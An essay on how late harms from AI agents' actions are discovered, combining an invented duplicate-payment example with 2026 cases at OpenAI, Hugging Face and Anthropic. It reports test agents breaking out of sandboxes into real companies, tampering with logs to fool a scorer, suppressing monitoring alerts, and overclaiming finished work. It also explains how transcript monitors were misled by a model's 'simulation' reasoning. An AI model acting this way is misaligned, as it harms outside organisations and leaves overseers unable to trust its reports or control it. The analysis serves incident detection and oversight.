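# How late harms from AI agents' actions are discovered

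## What has to happen before a late harm is found

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by acting on other software. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or makes payments, often without a person approving each step. Some of its mistakes are obvious almost at once. In July 2025 the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his application's production database, a case that *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) recounts. People notice this kind of mistake because an application stops working without its database.

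Some mistakes by AI agents don't stop anything from running. A late harm is damage that results from an agent's completed action and that nobody recognises as damage at the time. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and would have to correct its errors. The affected party is whoever suffers the harm, inside or outside the operator.

In an invented example, a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. On 3 March the agent orders a payment of €8,400 for a packaging invoice. The connection to the bank times out before the bank confirms the order, so the agent sends it again, and the bank carries out both. The company is both the operator and the affected party, because it is now €8,400 short. Its accountant finds the duplicate in April.

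### Five dates in one case

The action took place on 3 March. The damage started on 5 March, when the bank debited the account for the second time. On 12 March the supplier's monthly statement arrived, showing an unexplained credit of €8,400 to the company. A clerk mistook the credit for a rebate and filed the statement. The statement was the first signal, meaning the first observation that could have revealed the harm, whether or not anyone understood it.

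Discovery, the moment the operator recognises that harm has occurred, came on 14 April, when the accountant compared the March bank statement with the invoice ledger and found two debits against one invoice. She did not yet know the cause, which could have been a bank error or a colleague paying the invoice by hand. Attribution, the tracing of the harm to the agent's action, came on 22 April, when an engineer opened the agent's transcript (the stored record of its reasoning, tool calls and results) and saw the timeout and the repeated order.

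| From | To | Days | What the interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action, 3 March | First signal, 12 March | 9 | Waiting for evidence to reach a person |
| First signal, 12 March | Discovery, 14 April | 33 | Evidence in hand that nobody understood |
| Start of damage, 5 March | Discovery, 14 April | 40 | Money missing without the company's knowledge |
| Action, 3 March | Discovery, 14 April | 42 | Latency in its usual sense |
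| Action, 3 March | Attribution, 22 April | 50 | Time in which the agent could repeat the error uncorrected |

Unless qualified, "latency" means the 42 days from action to discovery. But the company could also truthfully announce that it had traced the fault within eight days, counting from discovery to attribution.

Here the damage came two days after the action. With flawed code the gap can be years, since the flaw may do nothing until an attacker uses it. English negligence law deals with the same problem by setting time limits that start from different dates. Under the *Limitation Act 1980* a claimant ordinarily has six years from the date the claim accrued, which *Trainer v Cramer Pelmont (a firm)* places at the point where the claimant suffers real damage, as distinct from minimal damage. For hidden damage, the Act also allows three years from the day the claimant first had the knowledge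 needed to sue, if that period ends later. That knowledge includes the fact that the damage was attributable to the act in question, so this period starts only after something close to attribution. The knowledge also includes whatever the claimant could reasonably have been expected to find out, so a signal the claimant ought to have understood may be enough to start the period. The *Latent Damage Act 1986* sets an outer limit of fifteen years from the negligent act, even if the claimant still knows nothing.

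A signal is harder to distinguish from a discovery than the example suggests. Under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, companies must report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming "aware" of it, where feasible. *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, treats an organisation as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. After a first tip, it may investigate briefly without yet counting as aware. If an outsider sends clear proof, such as a customer's file that reached the wrong person, the organisation counts as aware immediately. Two organisations that receive the same tip at the same time could therefore record different but defensible discovery dates.

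Reporting forms settle some of this by prescribing which times to record. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a common *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) with separate fields for the times of occurrence, detection, resolution and closure. An incident can be closed only after the institution has identified the causes, so closure is close to attribution. The format has no field for the time of the first signal. A bank that reported a case like the duplicate payment would enter a date in early March for occurrence and 14 April for detection, and the structured data would not show that the supplier's statement lay in a folder for 33 days.

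### The channels

A discovery channel is the route by which the operator first learns of a harm. The FSB format lists ten external channels and six internal ones, plus "unknown" and "other". Six broader channels are enough for most agent cases.

| Channel | Who observes | What trace they observe | What prompts them to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | The operator's accountants | A difference between two separately kept records of the same transactions | A routine, such as month-end |
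| Audit | Internal or outside reviewers | Stored records, including old transcripts | A schedule, or news of a similar harm elsewhere |
| Complaint | The affected party, often a customer | Its own loss, such as a wrong charge | The wish to have the loss put right |
| Downstream failure | Whoever runs or uses a dependent system | An outage, an error message, a missing file | Something has stopped working |
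| External notification | A researcher, bank, police force or other outsider | Traces on the outsider's own systems or in public | The outsider's own work |
| Live monitoring | The operator's staff or software | The agent's actions as they happen | An alert rule |

The rows overlap. A complaint from an outside customer is also a form of external notification, but it has its own row because the customer has lost something and wants it back, while a researcher or a police force usually has another reason to write. Retrospective audits re-examine past actions to find harms that were missed at the time.

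Often several channels are involved in one case, and someone has to decide which to record as the source of the discovery. An unofficial guide to the FSB format, *Group 2 · fields 25–46*, recommends the one through which the institution first became aware. If a customer reports a problem and the security team later confirms it, the entry is "Customer or Client". By that rule, the duplicate payment should be recorded as discovered through reconciliation, because the supplier's statement came first but didn't make anyone aware of the problem.

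The example also shows that discovery depends heavily on who loses money. The supplier was €8,400 better off and had little reason to pursue the matter. If the agent had underpaid by the same amount, the supplier would probably have complained within weeks. The overpayment would have caused a downstream failure only if the account had run out of money. Live monitoring could have caught the second payment order within seconds, but only if someone had already written a rule against paying the same invoice number twice.

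### Active and passive detection

In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) sorts the ways fraud is detected by the effort behind them. Active detection comes from a process or effort designed to find fraud, such as surveillance or examining documents. Detection is passive when the organisation learns of the fraud without any effort of its own, such as when the police call, the fraudster confesses or somebody finds it by accident. ACFE puts tips and external audits in between because they can be either. An organisation that runs a hotline and answers it, for example, has made an effort to get tips.

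For an agent's operator, reconciliation, internal audit and live monitoring are active ways to detect harm. Downstream failures and most notifications from outside are passive. Complaints, like tips in ACFE's classification, fall between the two, because an operator can make this passive channel partly active by giving customers a working address and reading what they send.

Active detection methods are associated with shorter delays. Frauds that surveillance or monitoring uncovered had lasted a median of 6 months, compared with 24 months for those that the police disclosed. This comparison overstates how much switching to active methods would shorten delays, because frauds that reach the police first have often already escaped the employer's own checks and so tend to be harder to detect.

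### Four conditions

Whatever the channel, a late harm is found only if four things happen. A trace of the harm must survive until someone looks, someone must see the trace, that person must recognise that something is wrong, and the news must reach a person at the operator who can act on it.

A harm can be discovered after the records needed for attribution are gone. In the example, the bank keeps its statements, but suppose the company deletes transcripts after 30 days. The transcript of 3 March disappears on 2 April. On 14 April the accountant still finds the duplicate on the bank statement, but the engineer has no transcript to check, and the agent may go on repeating orders after every timeout. The same problem is well documented in computer security. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a firm that investigates intrusions, warns that victims who follow the standard practice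 of keeping logs for 90 days cannot establish how attackers got in if the attackers have stayed much longer than that. In one family of cases, they had stayed for an average of 393 days.

A person can see evidence of a harm without recognising it. The clerk read the statement, but he didn't have the ledger showing a single invoice for €8,400 to compare it with. Harm from a wrong action often looks like an ordinary entry until someone compares it with the record of what should have happened, so reconciliation can find harms that a casual reader misses.

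News gets lost inside organisations as well as between them. If a supplier's clerk mentions the odd credit to the company's delivery driver, the first three conditions are met but the fourth is not. The EDPB advises companies to direct all security-related events to a designated person and to report breaches to the right level of management. Where one company processes data for another, the processor must tell its client about a breach without undue delay, and the EDPB considers the client aware only once the processor has done so.

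Some harms meet none of the four.

### Why agents make discovery harder

The first obstacle to finding a late harm is the volume of evidence. In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took some 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), or very roughly 150 to 180 an hour, and most of them failed. In its own account, Hugging Face named "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" as one of the things agents change. Even if every trace survives in such a case, it is hard for a person to pick out the one that matters.

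Agents also act on systems that belong to others. Much of the evidence is then on machines the operator cannot inspect, and the people who see it may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose. Unlike a data processor, which has a contract with its client and a legal duty to report problems, a stranger whose server an agent has damaged has no contract with the operator and no duty to tell it. The harm is also harder to attribute. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need the agent's activity logs, documentation of and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. For the double payment, that evidence is split between the company, which has the transcript, and the bank, which would have to explain why its confirmation never arrived.

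The third difficulty is that agents write many of the records about their own work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and then checked the recorded tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. Even one distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

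The rates may not carry over between file review and bookkeeping because the tasks differ. But *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes a separate experiment that also found false reports of finished work, in another setting. The researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. Across nine deployments, the share of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the step was no more finished than before.

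Transcripts are still useful. Smyth and colleagues caught the false reports because the tool calls contradicted them. The agent's summary is less reliable, and it is what a busy operator reads. If the payment agent ends its day with the line "packaging invoice paid", the line is accurate but doesn't show that the invoice was paid twice. The bank statement shows the duplicate because the agent had no part in writing it.

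An independent record must also be stored where the agent can't access it. According to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a production database and its automated snapshots in February 2026. The data was restored a day later only because Amazon's support staff had another, internal snapshot.

### What the published cases can support

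Collections of agent incidents have grown quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws 695 incidents from the 3,754 records in two public repositories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events, but 285 of these are researchers' demonstrations or vulnerabilities disclosed to vendors, and only 5 of those 285 involved actual harm. The registry records how each event became public, but the operator may have learned of it months earlier or through another channel. Kumar, HN and colleagues also warn that their counts cannot be used to calculate failure rates, and that cross-checking sources cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

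Cases with a dated action and a dated discovery are far fewer, and several of them come from tests. The Hugging Face intrusion began in one of OpenAI's security evaluations. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. A laboratory running such a test probably keeps fuller transcripts than a company that uses an agent to pay its bills, and has more reason to reread them. These cases can therefore show how a harm was found or stayed hidden, but not how often either happens.

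## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face: an outage, a victim's report and an alert

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both OpenAI, which operated the agents, and Hugging Face, the main affected party, published dated accounts. In a technical report that August, OpenAI timed the key events to the minute and described three occasions before the break-in when its staff noticed agents misbehaving.

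### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment with no direct internet connection, but it could fetch software packages through a server in OpenAI's research network.

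In May, agents in earlier training runs had discovered they could leave files on this package server for other agents to read. Their notes grew into an improvised message board, and agents that later took the test used it too. Agents also found ways to reach the internet through the server.

No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks across many attempts, and some may be impossible. Agents looking for another way to pass guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. On 11 July they broke into its production systems using flaws in its software and login credentials they had found exposed online. By 13 July they had copied private data and four private code repositories.

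### The signals and the responses

| Date (2026) | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about a port sweep, a scan for ways into other machines | Responders trace the scan to ExploitGym; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
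| 4 July | The package server fails under heavy agent activity | Staff begin to restore it |
| 5 July | After a monitoring alert, responders find signs that agents have taken over the server | OpenAI takes it offline and builds a replacement; security tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, whose detection software links several unusual events | Hugging Face removes the intruder and replaces the stolen credentials |
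| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of an intrusion by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server | OpenAI begins to shut the test down |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies' records match |

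OpenAI's agents left traces that apparently nobody noticed at the time. Agents wrote their first file to the package server on 20 April. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's site, so Hugging Face also had a trace more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has no evidence that the two episodes were connected.

The alert of 27 June worked as intended. Responders investigated it and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages and to get into the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the test continue. My best guess is that the scan seemed innocent once it was traced to ExploitGym, because people expect a test of hacking skill to produce traffic that looks like hacking. The scan did come from ExploitGym, but that didn't explain why the agents were exploring OpenAI's own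 network.

According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered on 5 and 6 July. One team had seen it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. The trace had survived, but news of it had not reached anyone who had both the whole picture and the authority to stop the tests.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first signal of the harm to the company itself. It described AI agents that had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, apparently using a framework built for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents in a security test had taken over one of OpenAI's own servers, so anyone who knew of both incidents had reason to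 check for a connection.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but it was asking as a possible victim. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates that contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The table above makes an earlier response look easier than it would have been, because it leaves out every alert that led nowhere. It is hard to judge how much these signals should have stood out without knowing how many of those other alerts the same staff handled between May and July.

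### Why the outage did not end the matter

People responding to a downstream failure focus on restoring whatever has stopped working, so they look for the fault that brought it down. Once they have fixed that fault, they have no obvious reason to keep investigating, and they may never discover damage that the same cause has done elsewhere or is about to do.

OpenAI's responders examined the failed server rather than treating it as overloaded and restarting it. They found an unauthorised user account and changes that pointed to a takeover at administrator level. They preserved the server's storage, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route that the agents had used. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that develops the server software.

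The outage was an effective way of discovering one harm. The agents had gained administrator access on 26 June, and OpenAI found out nine days later. OpenAI might have taken much longer if the agents had sent less traffic, because the volume of activity made the server fail.

But closing one route did not stop the agents, which were looking for any way out. The replacement server was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Later that day it rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses. This meant that something was still trying to get out, though it could also have been mistaken for proof that the repair had worked. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again, and they had a new message board the same day.

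A repair can also destroy evidence that a wider inquiry would need. According to Willison, OpenAI deleted the agents' messages while fixing the server. A copy presumably survived in the preserved storage, but an operator that wipes and reinstalls a failed machine would have no copy.

OpenAI reports no second outage while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face, and copying someone else's data through a working server doesn't cause one.

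### An alert about something else

The alert that finally led OpenAI to the break-in was about a different attack, in which agents were targeting OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, nearly six days after the last recorded action against Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server. OpenAI says the attacks on its infrastructure played no part in the Hugging Face compromise.

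In one test run on 19 July, agents based on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the server's cache, and used them to regain administrator access. If all the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have occurred, and OpenAI would have had to find the break-in some other way.

Responders began to stop the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents interfered with the tool. But if agents can obtain the monitor's credentials, live monitoring is a less independent way to discover harm than a bank statement or a customer's complaint.

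OpenAI has since expanded a second kind of monitoring, in which software examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. Before July, it used this mainly on internal coding work. The company estimates that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

That may well be true, but paging staff only helps if they act, and on 27 June responders had an alert, traced it correctly and let the test run. A new rule addresses this more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious warning is a false positive. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether staff treat a warning traced to the hacking test as a false positive.

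### Matching the two companies' records

The agents had been storing files in somebody's account on an outside storage service. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

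Neither company could easily have traced the break-in to OpenAI's agents on its own. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done, but not who was running it. OpenAI knew that its agents held Hugging Face credentials, but this didn't prove that they had broken in, because agents had collected some credentials that people had left exposed online. OpenAI also had transcripts of the agents' work, but no particular reason before 20 July to search them for an attack on Hugging Face.

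The method resembles reconciling two companies' accounts. Each company had its own record of the same events, and a credential could link the records as an invoice number would, because it is a long and practically unique string of characters. OpenAI treated the matching credentials only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the server name, or whether anyone there had recognised whose it was.

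The match also depended on records that might not have survived. Hugging Face wrote in its later technical timeline that it had reconstructed the intruder's actions from logs on a code sandbox and had counted only the actions it could recover.

Hugging Face first tried to read the logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then used an openly available model on its own machines and finished in hours work that it would have expected to take days.

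Ten days after the companies had established whose agents were responsible, they were still working out whose machines the agents had passed through. On 30 July, Hugging Face issued a correction about an outside system that the agents had used, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An unknown third party had set up the system and labelled it with the name of a known security benchmark, CyberGym.

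### Counting the days

| Starting point | Days to 20 July | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|
| First staff observation, about 26 May | 55 | Time since someone at OpenAI had seen the behaviour |
| First alert, 27 June | 23 | Time since OpenAI's monitoring had picked it up |
| Server found compromised, 5 July | 15 | Time since OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a system |
| Hugging Face compromised, 11–13 July | 7 to 9 | Latency in its usual sense |
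| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 4 | Time in which the harm was public but OpenAI had not connected it with its agents |
| Alert of 19 July | 1 | Speed of the investigation that succeeded |

Only the interval of 7 to 9 days runs from the harmful action to its discovery. The break-in at Hugging Face had not yet happened during the first 46 of the 55 days. The two longest intervals mostly measure how long OpenAI had a chance to prevent the harm, which matters at least as much to Hugging Face. Including the 55 days in a table of latencies would therefore mix a failure to prevent harm with a failure to notice it.

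The end point is also debatable. The more useful date is 20 July, when OpenAI learned that the agents were its own, because it could not correct anything before then. But OpenAI knew by 17 July that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, and on a literal reading that counts as discovery. Latency would then be 4 to 6 days, and 20 July would be only the date of attribution.

Breach studies measure dwell time from the start of a break-in until the victim detects the intruder. Hugging Face published its account on a Thursday and said it had detected the intruder "earlier this week". The break-in began the Saturday before, so dwell time was at most five days. Hugging Face found the harm before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had been receiving warnings for weeks.

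### Who found it

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described how the agents had reached Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had found the break-in itself. The Record, a security news site, noted that the company did not say how long the agent had access before detection.

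The statement is right about the activity on OpenAI's network. OpenAI's tool raised the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI's staff found the credentials and called Hugging Face. The statement also credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its side. It omits that OpenAI learned of its role only by comparing findings with a victim that had gone public four days earlier, and that OpenAI's staff had seen related behaviour in May, June and early July.

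An incident form with a single field for the discovery channel could not record all this. If the field records what first made the operator aware, OpenAI would have to enter live monitoring for the attack on its own systems. External notification is the better entry for the harm to Hugging Face, although OpenAI had to ask before Hugging Face could tell it.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents in this incident had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that agents in other tests had entered a few more. In two of the four accounts, the agents had only read what was there. Someone whose account has only been read may find nothing to complain about or repair, and may learn of it only if the operator tells them. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of past runs, and other laboratories began to search their own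 test records.

### What the independent review adds

OpenAI gave outside researchers access to some of the evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

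Their review does little to test OpenAI's account of its own detection. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A scope note in METR's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face* excludes the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's own investigation. The evidence for the observation in May and the alert of 19 July is therefore only what OpenAI has chosen to publish, and Hugging Face's disclosure independently confirms only what happened on its own side.

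The review provides more information about whether the agents were hiding their actions. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that some had tried to tamper with logs so that the test's scorer would accept their cheating. Successful tampering might have left investigators with false records. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed had altered the logs its graders and monitors ultimately received. It also found little evidence that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

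Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed to a section of the full review headed "Agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans". I think this makes the missed signals more worrying, because agents that were trying to hide their actions could presumably have gone unnoticed for longer.

There was also far too much material for three people to read. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of messages at more than 70,000. According to details from the full review in the LessWrong discussion, the reviewers relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the attack, and the work used roughly $400,000 of computing at list prices.

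In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. An AI's summary of the transcript was misleading because it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers had no specific evidence that the AI had played the matter down on purpose.

### What California's lawsuit adds

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI's own chronology considerably supports that allegation. "Ignored" best fits 27 June, when staff understood at least part of what was happening and let it continue, and "missed" fits 16 July.

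The attorney general's complaint says OpenAI claimed to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. By OpenAI's published account, however, its staff knew on 5 July that agents had taken over a server, and its own alert on 19 July came before the exchange with Hugging Face. The complaint is more accurate about the harm to Hugging Face, which OpenAI connected with its agents only through that company.

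The suit also raises doubts about monitoring since July. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published.

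According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and both the company and third parties have identified further attacks since July. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Readers can't tell from the total alone how each loss of control was discovered or how long that took.

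## Anthropic and Google: searching old test records

OpenAI's statement of 21 July 2026 about Hugging Face prompted its rival Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the transcripts of its own hacking tests. Anthropic had been running these tests since February 2025 and still had a large store of transcripts. On 23 July its staff began looking for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed, and they stopped all the company's hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that they identified three break-ins at real organisations on 24 July.

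The search covered 141,006 runs. The earliest break-in happened in April, so its latency was between 85 and 114 days. The search took only the last two of those days.

On Monday 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the security company that had built the tests. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three. Neither had detected the activity, so without the search they might never have contacted Anthropic about it.

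### Three break-ins and their traces

All three break-ins began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker has to get into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the access open.

In one exercise, the fictional target had almost the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company's website and attacked it. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. It also came across accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left. The company's staff could have seen those names too, but odd test accounts are easy to mistake for junk registrations.

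Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious software package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get into the company's live database. PyPI's automated security systems removed the package within an hour, without needing to know who wrote it. Claude's role became public only when Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July.

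Someone using the name Boyd later identified the package. Hakan (2026), in *The recent Anthropic security incident*, confirms this and dates Boyd's notes to about early August, shortly after Anthropic published its account.

The third model, built for internal research, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. Later in the run, it wrote in the transcript that the target was real and not part of the exercise, and it stopped. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection before the July search.

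The statement could go unread because Anthropic did not routinely read every transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says the company had monitored some high-risk tests, in some cases live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling works badly for rare events. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. If a company hypothetically reviewed a random 5% of its runs, it would have a 5% chance of sampling an incident confined to one run, and a 19% chance of sampling at least one run from an incident spread over four. The reviewer would also have to recognise the incident.

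### The transcripts that the first search left out

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly, so in July it relied on AI agents to do the search and focused them on runs where it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's alignment assessment of 9 September says the search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR to review.

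A scan of the missing set revealed a fourth incident, from January 2026. It was the oldest break-in but the last one found, six to eight months after it happened.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model identified the task as now impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. After seven more attempts to abort, it explored further, reached a machine belonging to a third party and found a file containing a password. It used the password to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. The session ended when the model ran out of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process.

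Someone with no knowledge of hacking could have understood the signal in the repeated attempts to quit. A simple rule that sent any run with several failed abort commands to a person would have flagged this transcript in January. It might not have revealed the break-in, but it would have given someone a reason to read on.

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included every transcript from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as transcripts from training environments, subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and kept 9.2 million, about 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

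That wording does not rule out milder cases. In August, Anthropic had already reported that a separate check of recent internal tests found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of. None of these had led to the compromise of outside systems.

### What four out of four proves

The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, but four cases are too few to show that it would have found any others that existed.

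Let *s* be the search's sensitivity, the probability that it finds an incident that exists. If each find is independent, the probability of finding all four is *s*⁴. A search with 90% sensitivity would find all four about 66% of the time, and one with 50% sensitivity would still find them all about 6% of the time.

Statisticians conventionally rule out only values of *s* that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. Solving *s*⁴ = 0.05 gives *s* of about 0.47. So, at 95% one-sided confidence, a search that found all four test cases could still miss slightly more than half of the cases it is meant to find.

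The lack of a fifth case also limits how many similar incidents the search could plausibly have missed. Even at a pessimistic sensitivity of 47%, if there had been four more, the search would have missed all four about 8% of the time, and if there had been five, it would have missed all five about 4% of the time. It could therefore have missed a handful, but almost certainly not dozens.

Both calculations overstate how well the search works, because Anthropic knew about the four cases before the search began. Its staff could choose what to look for with those transcripts in mind. The four cases also all came from one partner's tests and involved an open internet connection, which is what the first stage searched for. An incident that left no network or web address in the transcript would not have reached the second stage.

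Counting runs instead of incidents doesn't strengthen the estimate much. The four incidents comprised seven runs, and finding all seven would raise the lower limit to about 65%. But four of those runs were attempts at the same exercise that hit the same company, so a search that finds one will probably find the other three.

Anthropic would also learn little from reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first stage rejected. If reviewers read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% contained one, but that could still mean up to about 470,000 transcripts with incidents.

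Planted cases would be a better test. One team could alter old transcripts to contain realistic break-ins of many kinds, and another could run the search without knowing which transcripts had been altered. Finding all of 29 planted cases would put the lower limit on the share of break-ins the search finds at 90%, and finding all of 59 would put it at 95%. The result would still depend on how well the planted cases resembled harms that nobody has yet thought of.

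### Which monitors would have noticed

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through monitoring tools that it uses elsewhere, to see whether they would have raised an alarm.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block hacking in released models, judging actions alone | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged | More than 40% of turns flagged |
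| "Auto mode", which checks a coding agent's actions before they run | 66% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | About 1% of actions flagged; incident probably missed | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged | Incident flagged |

The classifiers would have ended all three sessions, since a single flagged turn is enough. They would also have ended almost any legitimate hacking test. When Anthropic ran them on the full transcripts, they raised a flag within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. Anthropic therefore runs hacking tests without the classifiers or auto mode.

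The offline monitor's result for Mythos 5 matters most for retrospective audits. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor, also a language model, relied on this description and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the tool calls and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

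Removing the reasoning everywhere would create the opposite problem. The monitor caught the research model's break-in largely because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed the incident otherwise. This suggests that the harm may have been hard to see from just the tool calls and results. An auditor would therefore do better to run the check both with and without the reasoning, and look at whatever either version flags.

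Mythos 5's stated belief was also poor evidence about its surroundings. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly said the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

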